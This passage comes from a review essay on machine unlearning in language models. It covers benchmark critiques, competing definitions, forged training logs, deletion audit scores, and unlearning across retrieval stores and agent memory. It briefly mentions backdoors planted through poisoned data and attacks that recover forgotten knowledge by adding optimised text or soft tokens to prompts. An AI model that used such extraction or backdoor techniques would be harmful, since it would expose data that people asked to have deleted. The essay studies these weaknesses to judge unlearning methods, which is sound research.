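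Because these tests keep the two sets apart, a method can do well by recognising which set a question comes from. Thaker and colleagues put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. A retrained model invented an answer about the forgotten author and answered correctly about the other. A model trained through preference optimisation to decline questions about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. In the published example, ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, answered both correctly, including the one about the author it should have forgotten. Gradient ascent did about as well on paired questions as on single ones, although its answers about the remembered authors were worse to begin with.

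Another test replaced one wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The correct answer was still there, and the original model generally did slightly better on the altered questions. In a model treated with RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% across all subjects. A student who mentioned the virus in an ordinary biology question might get a much worse answer.

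The simplest demonstration was a filter that left the model's parameters unchanged. It searched each question and answer for the full name of an author the model was meant to forget and, if it found one, replaced the answer with an apology. On TOFU's largest forget set, it blocked 99.7% of the forbidden questions and none of the permitted ones, though it missed a case that gave only the author's surname.

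ECO's result on WMDP depended on the test software, which introduced each question with its topic. The topics of the harmless questions usually included the word "college", and the classifier in an early version of ECO had learned to rely on that word. Without the introductions, it sorted only 37% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

These results support the case for a retrained reference. The keyword filter would fail TOFU's original comparison because it returns a fixed apology, while a retrained model gives wrong answers about the missing authors. But a reference only helps if researchers ask the right questions, since a method could match the retrained model on every question about a single author and still fail when a user asks about two at once.

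Thaker and colleagues are also more tolerant of filters than Yoon and colleagues are. They consider a filter a reasonable solution when users can reach a model only through its provider's service. They object to methods that researchers have fitted, knowingly or not, to the test.

### Skills that outlast the examples

Even thorough questioning about the forget set can miss what a model learned from it. Yoon and colleagues call a skill or habit a derived capability if training on the forget set plausibly produced it and it extends beyond the set's examples. A backdoor from poisoned data is one kind, since an attacker plants it to change the model's behaviour on new inputs.

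In their main example, a company trains a model on step-by-step mathematics solutions written by a leading AI model, although that model's provider forbids customers from training competing models on its output. The company's model becomes better at mathematics in general. Later, the company has to make the model unlearn the solutions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model solved 40% of new problems before this training and 60% afterwards. The company now teaches it to refuse every problem in the copied set. The model scores zero on those problems and appears to have forgotten them, but it still solves 60% of new ones. If a model retrained without the solutions would solve only 40%, unlearning in the strict sense must also remove the 20-point gain. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and would call a method that preserves the gain useful but not unlearning.

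That seems right for this dispute, because the provider objects to the benefit the company received, not to the risk that its model will reproduce a solution. The FTC's order against Everalbum had a similar purpose. It matters much less for an ordinary erasure request, because one person's forum posts rarely give a model a measurable skill.

The mathematics case may also be easier than it looks. If the company used the solutions only in a late stage of training and kept a copy of the model from before that stage, it could return to the copy and repeat the later training without them. This would achieve exact unlearning with a fraction of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. Skills that a model learned from millions of web pages throughout training are far harder to remove.

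Yoon and colleagues want researchers to detect derived capabilities by testing models on new problems of the same kind and checking whether a little harmless training restores the skill in the unlearned model but not in the retrained reference. Under the same standard, the unlearned model should still be able to do anything the reference can do.

### Five objections and the replies

Yoon and colleagues answer five opposing views. Many safety researchers would say that making a model forget a dangerous subject is unlearning in the ordinary sense, and that it has the advantage of not requiring the training data. Yoon and colleagues reply that this goal depends on somebody's policy, while a forget set gives an objective target. This overstates the contrast, because someone also has to choose the forget set, as the Spiderman example showed. Researchers who use the strict definition must still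 decide how to measure the distance from the reference and how much to tolerate. The better argument is that the two goals need different tests, whoever makes the choices.

Yoon and colleagues concede that preventing a model from outputting the content is often enough if the only danger is that users will see it. It is not enough if the company has to remove the data's influence, or if the content must stay hidden after someone compresses the model or trains it further. The relearning experiments support this. The concession is a large one, though, because preventing the output may be all a safety team needs when the model stays on its provider's servers.

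In practice, hardly anyone can afford to retrain a leading model, and outsiders usually don't have the data. Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal stays the same even if it is hard to reach. They say researchers can use a stand-in for the reference, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy from before the data was added, if they state what it leaves out. Otherwise, researchers should describe their result as something other than unlearning. This is a sound rule for honest reporting. But a small model may never have had the skill being tested, so a stand-in could be least reliable for the derived capabilities that Yoon and colleagues care most about.

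Others doubt that anyone wants a model like the retrained reference. Such a model may invent answers about a subject it no longer knows, and it may still answer correctly if permitted documents contain the answer. Yoon and colleagues reply that both results are consistent with removing the forget set, and that a person who wants the model to say nothing is asking for something else. The reply is correct, but it does little to help someone like Ingrid if her main worry is that strangers will learn of her illness.

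The last suggestion is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each label comes with its own guarantee and a matching test. Since they accept this, they have little reason to keep insisting on reserving the word. Marino and colleagues prevent confusion by stating that they use "unlearning" for any technique that changes a model's parameters. The main problem is that some researchers promise deletion in a paper's introduction and then report only that the model failed to answer. A new name would not fix this unless the tests changed too.

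### Unlearning and untraining

Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind and colleagues propose rival terminology in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They use "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call machine unlearning, and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, starting from some representative examples. Triantafillou also worked on "UnUnlearning" and on Bogen and colleagues' critique.

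The names "untraining" and "unlearning" follow a distinction statisticians draw between training and learning. Training fits a model to particular examples, and learning means the model also does well on new ones. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the examples of unwanted behaviour that the developer lists, and $S^{\text{full}}$ all such examples in $D$. The goal of untraining is to match a model trained on $D \setminus S$, and the goal of unlearning is to match one trained on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$. The two goals are the same if the developer lists every example.

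How far they differ otherwise depends on how strongly the model has memorised the listed examples. For an example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $A$ is the training procedure and $f$ a model that it produces. The score is the difference that including the example makes to the chance of getting that same example right.

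If a photograph of a cat is wrongly labelled "chair", a model trained on it might give that label 95% of the time, and a model trained without it 1% of the time (these and the following percentages are invented). The score is the difference, 0.94. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat, the figures might be 99% and 98%, a score of 0.01. A developer can untrain a few ordinary cat photographs and leave the model almost as it is, because it would recognise those cats anyway, but making it unlearn cats would require a drastic change.

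Tests that suit one goal can therefore mislead about the other. A membership inference attack is an attempt to detect whether particular examples were in the training data. If it fails on the listed examples, that is some evidence of untraining, but little evidence about whether the model still knows the subject, which it could have learned from other examples.

| Goal | Yoon and colleagues' term | Triantafillou and colleagues' term |
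|---|---|---|
| Match a model trained without the listed examples | Machine unlearning | Untraining |
| Remove a whole concept, given some examples of it | Usually suppression, editing or alignment, depending on the method | Unlearning |

The two usages conflict. A developer that announced it had unlearned 50 virology papers would be claiming to have removed only those papers' influence under Yoon and colleagues' usage, but the whole subject of virology under Triantafillou and colleagues' usage.

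Triantafillou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues disagree less about substance than about the word "unlearning". Both groups want researchers to name a retrained reference, and unlearning in Triantafillou's sense is the same operation as in Yoon's, but with a larger forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues note that Yoon and colleagues had a similar motivation but a different perspective. The groups differ mainly over dangerous knowledge, which Yoon and colleagues treat as a question of policy and Triantafillou and colleagues treat as a question about training data.

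On that point, the untraining paper claims less than its definition suggests. It acknowledges that a developer may be unable to list every example of a behaviour. It also excludes general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, because no particular subset of the data is responsible for them. Much of what worries safety researchers, such as the ability to reason about toxic chemistry, is a general ability of this kind.

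"Untraining" is nevertheless a good name for deletion requests, because it does not suggest that the model will lose its knowledge of the subject. But lawyers such as Hutson and colleagues already use "unlearning" for these requests, and Yoon and colleagues want to keep that usage.

### Whether anyone could check

All these definitions depend on a comparison with a retrained model, which a company that still needs to unlearn doesn't have, since retraining would have removed the need. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes such definitions as "generally not auditable" and proposes instead testing the model's outputs for statistical independence. The paper proves that a model that passes this test and remains useful approximately meets the usual standard. The test would be easier to carry out, but Lee and colleagues' bilingual model is a reason for caution,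 because it relearned Korean much faster even though its outputs barely differed from the reference model's.

Cost is not the only obstacle. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training on different data can produce the same parameters. Their argument starts from the standard training step,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L_i(w_t).$$

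Here $w_t$ is the model's parameters at step $t$, $b$ the number of examples in the batch, $\eta$ the step size, and $\nabla L_i$ the gradient for example $i$, which determines how that example would change the parameters. Only the average of the gradients affects the result. In a model with a single parameter, if a batch contains Ingrid's record with a gradient of 4 and another record with a gradient of 2, the average is 3. Two other people's records with gradients of 1 and 5 also average 3, so either batch would move the parameter to the same place.

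A dishonest company could use this to fake a deletion. Suppose a regulator asks for a log of the training run, with the parameters and the batch at every step, and checks it by repeating the steps. The company looks for batches that don't contain Ingrid's record but produce nearly the same adjustments, and enters them in the log in place of the real ones. Each false entry passes if

$$d\big(w_{t+1},\, g(w_t, \tilde{x}_t)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

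where $\tilde{x}_t$ is the substitute batch, $g$ the training step, $d$ a measure of distance, and $\epsilon$ the tolerance that the regulator has to allow because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. The log now describes a model that never saw Ingrid's data. The company has not changed the model at all.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging and report that it is possible with standard models and datasets. They acknowledge that a forged log that passes one checking scheme might fail another. Forging works better for a company than for a thief who wants to pass off a stolen model as his own, because the company already has the genuine log and needs to alter only the steps that involved Ingrid.

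Their conclusion that forging invalidates existing approximate methods goes too far as an objection to the strict definition, which compares the probabilities of all the models that a fixed training procedure might produce. Two procedures can produce the same model and still differ in these probabilities, just as a fair coin and a weighted coin can both land heads. Thudi and colleagues reply in effect that a company could choose its batches so that even the probabilities matched, but it would then be using a different training procedure. The definition is therefore coherent. However, a regulator sees only one model and cannot tell from it which procedure the company used.

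Unlearning can therefore be verified only by checking how the company carried it out. Thudi and colleagues require a procedure that removes the data's influence and evidence from the company that it followed that procedure correctly. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a program ran as claimed. This weakens Hutson and colleagues' idea that an auditor could check SISA by comparing the models from before and after a deletion. The comparison might show that the company had changed a shard, but not which records it had used, so the auditor would have to check the training run itself.

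### A score that the provider calculates

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, try to give users some evidence after a deletion request without an audit of this kind. The provider keeps both the original and the unlearned model and calculates

$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\big],$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of an answer, and each probability takes account of the question and the preceding tokens. If the original model gives every token a probability of 50% and the unlearned model gives it 0.5%, the gap $G$ is the logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. The "auditability" of a method is the chance that a random answer from the forget set has a larger gap than a random answer from the retain set. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

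None of the eleven methods tested met all four aims: being auditable, forgetting the target, keeping other knowledge and hiding the deletion from outsiders. These aims can conflict. For example, if a model behaves oddly only when asked about one person, outsiders can tell that this person requested a deletion.

The proposed remedy has two parts. GapWiden trains the unlearned model further until the gap on the forget set reaches a chosen size. GapVeil then conceals the difference from users. The original model drafts an answer, and the system rejects the draft if its gap is too large. The model then writes up to three more drafts, each time with words from the rejected ones blocked. If none passes, the system returns the draft with the smallest gap.

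On MUSE, average auditability rose from 0.846 to 0.993 for news and from 0.812 to 0.994 for books. But the average score for knowledge the system should have kept fell from 0.569 to 0.380 on the news data. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this to names and phrases that appear in both the forget and retain sets, a kind of overlap Thaker and colleagues had warned about. On TOFU, where the sets overlap less, the same score usually improved.

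The results also show that a model can forget material without giving clear evidence that it has. On the MUSE books, RMU scored 0.995 for forgetting but only 0.529 for auditability. It also scored zero for retained knowledge, so it had probably damaged the model's answers on both sets so evenly that the gap between them could not distinguish the sets.

However, the method is weak proof of deletion. The original model, which the provider trained on the user's data, still writes every answer. Under Yoon and colleagues' classification, this is an inference-time intervention, and a person with a right to erasure could reasonably object that the company is still using her data. A high score shows that the provider has made a second model that assigns low probability to certain answers. Suppressing information can produce this result as well as removing it can, and GapWiden trains the model specifically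 to raise the score.

The user also has to trust the provider's calculation, because both models must stay confidential. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the parameters might exploit the widened gap to extract the deleted data, so the method is unsuitable for models that anyone can download.

Tiwary and colleagues admit that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer. An auditor who verified every step of a retraining run would still need assurance that the company had stopped using the old model.

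## How surveys and policy reports responded

Newcomers to unlearning are more likely to start with a survey than a position paper, so the critiques' influence depends partly on whether surveys include them. Survey authors can change their definitions or categories in response to a critique, list its point as an open problem, cite it in passing or leave it out. They can also make the same point without reading the critique, so similar wording alone is weak evidence of influence.

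Some texts appeared before any of the general critiques, too early to respond to them. The interim international report on AI safety warned about fragile methods and damage to useful knowledge in May 2024. Sijia Liu and colleagues first posted *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, one of the field's main surveys, in February 2024, although *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it only in 2025. They wanted unlearning to remove both the influence of unwanted data and the associated capabilities. Critics later argued that these goals need different methods and tests.

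In March 2025, Geng, Li and colleagues acknowledged in *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* that they might have missed important work because the field was moving so fast. "UnUnlearning" was already public by then, as were the critiques by Bogen and colleagues and by Barez and colleagues, both of which had been out for only a few months.

Timing is a weaker excuse for later surveys. *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge" (Ren, Xing and colleagues, June 2025), proposed a new way to classify methods. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, October 2025) reviewed methods and tests, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, January 2026) covered similar topics. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, September 2026) extended the subject to AI agents.

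| Survey | Critical papers it cites | Use of the criticism | Treatment of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, preprint February 2024 | Predates the general critiques | Combines removing data influence with removing capabilities | Presents privacy and copyright protection as applications |
| Ren and colleagues, June 2025 | Thaker and colleagues, but not Shumailov, Bogen or Barez | Changes the classification of methods | Presents data-protection and AI laws as creating a need for unlearning |
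| Qiu and colleagues, October 2025 | Barez and colleagues | Names definition, evaluation and deployment as unsolved problems | Presents unlearning as a pivotal technique for copyright compliance and privacy |
| Lizzo and Heck, January 2026 | None of the main critiques | Lists guarantees and relearning as open problems, without citing the critiques | Starts from the GDPR and copyright, then asks what forgetting should mean |
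| Xu and colleagues, September 2026 | Bogen, Barez, Thaker, Thudi and their colleagues, but not Shumailov | Uses Bogen and colleagues' paper in its definitions and open problems, and Barez and colleagues' in passing | Denies that technical scores establish compliance |

### The same distinction without the same source

Ren and colleagues divide unlearning methods into those intended to remove knowledge and those intended to suppress it. Bogen and colleagues had organised their critique around the same two words six months earlier, but Ren and colleagues don't cite them, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. Ren and colleagues do cite Thaker and colleagues' paper on weak benchmarks and Deeb and Roger's relearning experiments, so the influence of those two papers is clear.

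The two distinctions also differ in that Bogen and colleagues classify a method by what it achieves, whereas Ren and colleagues first consider what its designers intended. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent as a removal method because its designers meant it to reverse the effect of training, but they argue that it acts as a suppression method in practice.

Part of their evidence comes from an earlier experiment on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. Ren and several others compared a model's internal representations of questions about three groups of authors: those it was supposed to forget, those it should remember, and those it had never encountered. The representations of all three groups were similar before unlearning. Afterwards, those for the remembered and never-encountered authors were still close together, but those for the forgotten authors had moved far away.

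The model had learned to recognise those authors and to answer badly when a prompt mentioned them. If it had really forgotten them, it should have treated them like authors who were not in its training data. This also helps explain why some models failed on Thaker and colleagues' paired questions, because the forbidden question dominates the representation of the whole prompt.

Ren and colleagues also describe attacks that recover supposedly forgotten answers. In one study, attackers with no access to the model's parameters recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding an optimised string of text to the prompt. Success with a stronger attack may not prove that unlearning failed, because the attack itself can supply the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a soft-token attack, which directly adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, could make a model produce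 information it had never seen.

The new classification conflicts with the survey's formal definition of unlearning, which is

$$p_u = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*).$$

Here $p^*$ is the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of output distributions the method could produce, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. The definition compares only outputs, so a model like Lee and colleagues' bilingual one could come close to satisfying it while retaining the knowledge. The definition therefore cannot distinguish between the two categories the survey depends on.

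Surveys also disagree about which methods remove information from a model. Ren and colleagues class Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method as suppression, because it trains the model to give substitute answers. Seven months later, Lizzo and Heck wrote that the same kind of training "effectively erases the original text associations". The relearning experiments on similar methods make "suppression" the safer description.

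### How the retrained model drops out of a test

Lizzo and Heck raise several of the critics' concerns without citing their papers. They write that poor performance on the forget set cannot show that the data is unrecoverable, and that nobody has practical guarantees at the scale of large language models. They also doubt that real information divides neatly into what a model should forget and what it should keep.

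Lizzo and Heck take this last doubt partly from BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Kale, Thaker and others, several of whom had also written the earlier critique of unlearning benchmarks. Like that critique, BLUR tests methods by mixing forbidden questions or terms into harmless ones. For example, a question about Botox as a migraine treatment is ordinary medicine, but the drug's active ingredient is also a potential weapon. Existing methods often did much worse on these mixed questions, and simple baselines sometimes beat more sophisticated methods. Lizzo and Heck's survey therefore includes Thaker and colleagues' criticism by way of BLUR, although it omits their position paper.

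Lizzo and Heck are less careful about the retrained reference in their survey. TOFU's score for forgetting is a p-value, which indicates how surprising the difference between two models' answers would be if the models behaved alike. TOFU compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten authors, so a high p-value is a good result. Lizzo and Heck instead describe a comparison with the original model, but still treat a high p-value as strong forgetting. Under that description, a method that did nothing would get a perfect score, because its answers would be identical to the original's.

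This is probably a mistake in the description and not in the scores. But it leaves out the standard that Yoon and colleagues consider essential, and newcomers may use this text to learn what the score means. Lizzo and Heck also describe values above 0.1 as "statistically significant forgetting", but a high p-value shows only that the test did not detect a difference, which a small test could easily miss. Lizzo and Heck's own method, UNLEARN, performed best in this comparison.

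### What the surveys promise about the law

The older legal promise is still common in introductions. Ren and colleagues say the GDPR requires model builders to delete data on request, but it is unsettled whether Article 17 covers a trained model. They also say the AI Act's rules on copyright and on publishing a summary of training data create a need for unlearning, though unlearning does not help produce such a summary.

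Their American example is weaker still. They cite President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, five months before their survey appeared. The order mentions "disassociability", which they interpret as separating personal data from its influence on computation. In privacy engineering, the word usually means processing data without linking it to particular people, which a company could do without deleting anything.

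Later in the survey, Ren and colleagues more cautiously suggest that suppression may be enough for many commercial uses, while data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal. They also looked for a commercial product that explicitly offered unlearning and found none, yet they illustrate the field in their introduction with a developer who offers it as a public service and updates the model whenever users submit requests.

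Lizzo and Heck make a similar shift between their introduction and their discussion of open problems. They begin with the GDPR and copyright disputes, then list benefits of unlearning "beyond compliance", as if compliance were already within reach. Near the end, they ask whether the law should define forgetting as a practical inability to reproduce the data or as a formal guarantee. Until regulators answer that question, a developer can't know whether an unlearning method complies.

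Xu and colleagues open with the €15 million fine that Italy's privacy regulator imposed on OpenAI in 2024, and note that a court later set it aside. The case is a reasonable example of legal risk but not of a failure to unlearn. The regulator's complaints included transparency, age checks and the legal basis for using personal data in training.

In their later discussion, Xu and colleagues depart more clearly from the usual promise. They say that the wording of regulations does not define a technical result that a method must achieve, and that test scores alone do not establish compliance or the authority to delete something. Hutson and colleagues, whom they do not cite, similarly doubt that running an unlearning procedure can fulfil a company's privacy duties.

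### Retrieval stores and agent memory

Xu and colleagues' main contribution concerns information outside the model. They say earlier surveys distinguish removal from suppression but pay less attention to coordinating changes to the model with deletions elsewhere. They cite six surveys together for several features, including this distinction, so the citation does not show that all six make it, though Ren and colleagues' survey does.

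Many current systems search a collection of documents before answering and add relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An AI agent may also save past conversations, summaries and plans to consult later. If a company removes a fact from the model but leaves it in one of these stores, the system can automatically put it back into the prompt. "UnUnlearning" mostly concerns users who reintroduce knowledge themselves, but here a user may bring the knowledge back without knowing that anyone removed it.

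Xu and colleagues give the example of a person's old address. An assistant saves the address in a record, includes it in a profile summary, and later stores an answer containing it in a cache, which holds earlier answers temporarily for reuse. Deleting the record leaves the address in the summary and the cache. Even if the company deletes those too, restoring a backup can bring the address back. Xu and colleagues use the term "split forgetting" for cases where information is removed from one place but another still reveals it.

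They define everything a company has to deal with as

$$\mathrm{Cl} = \mathrm{Seed} \cup \mathrm{Desc} \cup \mathrm{Restore}.$$

$\mathrm{Seed}$ contains the places that hold the information directly (the record in the example), $\mathrm{Desc}$ contains everything derived from them (the summary and cached answer), and $\mathrm{Restore}$ contains anything that could bring the information back (the backup). The equation specifies what the company has to find but not how to find it. A search for the original wording can miss a summary that uses different words, while a broader search may lead the company to delete unrelated material.

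Under this definition, the request mostly determines which latent information is covered. Separate facts that are merely correlated with the target are covered only if the request includes them. A company asked to delete Ingrid's diagnosis would not automatically have to delete a separate record of the drug she takes, even if the drug revealed the diagnosis. This keeps the task manageable but doesn't solve the critics' problem with deductions.

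Earlier surveys were more optimistic about retrieval. Ren and colleagues call RAG a promising way to handle repeated requests, because the company only has to update the retrieval store and doesn't damage the model each time. In their method, the store contains the data that the system is supposed to forget. When a user asks about it, the system finds the matching entry and adds an instruction to keep it confidential. This may be sensible for protecting a trade secret. For an erasure request, it has the same fault as a filter that recognises Ingrid, since the company has to keep her data to hide it.

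### Evidence from agents

The best direct evidence for Xu and colleagues' argument is an experiment by Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories and had an agent store both the raw text and summaries of it. They then deleted information in different ways and tried to extract the secrets word for word. The results below are for Gemma 3 12B, an open model, and GPT-4o-mini. A score of zero means they extracted nothing.

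| What the researchers changed | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted only the raw text | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Also rewrote the summaries | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The score fell to zero in the settings the researchers tested when they either completely purged the affected memories or replaced the secrets with deletion markers. These results show that derived copies can leak after a company deletes the original. But planted secrets are easier to trace than ordinary personal information, and the researchers did not test whether the secrets returned after later conversations or updates.

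Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove medical information from a model and its memory together. The model had eight billion parameters, and the system retrieved the five most relevant of 2,000 memory entries for each question. After they targeted 100 items for removal, searches of the memory no longer returned any of them. The score of a membership inference attack on those items also fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

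The model still answered 73.0% of the questions about the targeted items correctly. A model retrained without the items might also answer many of these questions from general medical knowledge, so the result does not prove that the removal failed. It does show that a model can still answer questions about items that a search no longer finds. The researchers checked the system immediately after deletion but not after a later change.

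Agents raise another problem, because unlearning a skill doesn't undo what an agent has already done with it. Cheng and Amiri (2025) made a model unlearn how to use 20% of its tools, such as programs it could call. Its score on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the other tools barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.3. This is encouraging for safety, because the target was a derived skill and the side effects were small. But if the model had already used a tool to write someone's address into a file, the address would still be there after the model unlearned the tool.

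No study that Xu and colleagues describe tests models, tools, shared memory and independent agents together. They propose reporting how much of a system a company has checked. Let $p$ be a route by which information could return, such as a cache, and $w_p$ the weight given to that route. Set $z_p$ to 1 if the company has finished testing the route and 0 otherwise, and $b_p$ to 1 if the route passed. The shares tested and passed are

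$$\frac{\sum_p w_p z_p}{\sum_p w_p} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sum_p w_p z_p b_p}{\sum_p w_p}.$$

Suppose a company lists five equally important routes, tests four and finds that three pass. It would report 80% of the routes as tested and 60% as passed. A regulator could then see that one route had failed and another was untested, which a single claim of successful unlearning would hide.

The company could still improve its score without improving the system. If it split one of the three routes that passed into three smaller ones, five of seven would pass, or 71%. Xu and colleagues warn about this, and they also warn that the score doesn't cover routes the company failed to list. The proposal would therefore work best if someone other than the company drew up the list. Xu and colleagues suggest that when components belong to another business, the report should state what nobody could inspect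 instead of leaving it out of the calculation.

### What the latest survey takes from the critics

Xu and colleagues make the most use of Bogen and colleagues' critique. They cite it when they define suppression, when they separate tests of refusal from tests of removal, and when they explain why the target of a request can be unclear. They also cite it on the need to resolve conflicts between deletion and duties to keep data. These borrowed points affect how the survey compares methods.

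Barez and colleagues' critique gets much less attention. Xu and colleagues cite it once, for the risk that repeated requests may undo earlier removals, damage the model or increase the resources needed for checking. They don't discuss its main argument, which is about rebuilding dangerous capabilities.

Other parts of the survey resemble critiques it omits. Xu and colleagues distinguish information that someone is allowed to put back into a system from forbidden information that returns. This distinction addresses a problem that "UnUnlearning" raised, but for related work they cite Peng and colleagues' method for letting models use facts supplied in a prompt.

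Like Yoon and colleagues, they also argue that stronger suppression doesn't necessarily mean better removal. Their evidence comes from OpenUnlearning, a 2025 project by Dorna and colleagues that compared methods under matched conditions. Gradient difference suppressed the forget set strongly but scored badly on privacy because it departed from the retrained reference. The ranking reversed in its favour when privacy was excluded from the overall score. This supports Yoon and colleagues' case for using the reference, though the survey doesn't mention their position paper.

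The survey also omits some of the strongest experiments. It covers several studies of relearning and compression, but not those by Deeb and Roger, Lee and colleagues, or O'Brien and colleagues. Those experiments bear directly on whether anyone can remove knowledge from the parameters. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the survey is exhaustive, and say that they lack complete records of their searches.

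### Critics who also build methods

Despite omissions like these, the people who develop unlearning and the people who criticise it overlap. Stephen Casper worked on Liu and colleagues' survey, Barez and colleagues' critique, and the data-filtering experiments in "Deep Ignorance". Nicolas Papernot, one of SISA's inventors, is among the five people who worked on both "UnUnlearning" and Bogen and colleagues' paper. He and Ilia Shumailov had also written with Thudi about forged deletions.

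Some critics went on to propose new methods. Fazl Barez and Mor Geva, who worked on the January 2025 critique, helped develop PISCES later that year. It looks for directions in a model's parameters that correspond to a concept and edits them. According to Xu and colleagues, PISCES affected other knowledge less and resisted relearning better than the methods its developers compared it with. Its effectiveness depends on identifying the right directions, and it leaves some parts of the model unchanged.

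Survey authors have also published criticism. Xiaoyu Xu, the first author of the September 2026 survey, led *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, which investigates whether unlearning is reversible. Sijia Liu, the first author of the earlier survey, worked on the 2026 paper *Leak@k*, which reports that information can reappear when researchers sample a model's answers repeatedly instead of once.

Given this overlap, survey authors as a group probably knew about the problems. Casper co-wrote both a survey and a critique, but his co-authors may not share all his views, and citing a critique does not show that anyone changed their mind. The overlap also excludes some authors, such as Lizzo and Heck, who neither wrote nor cited any of the main critiques.
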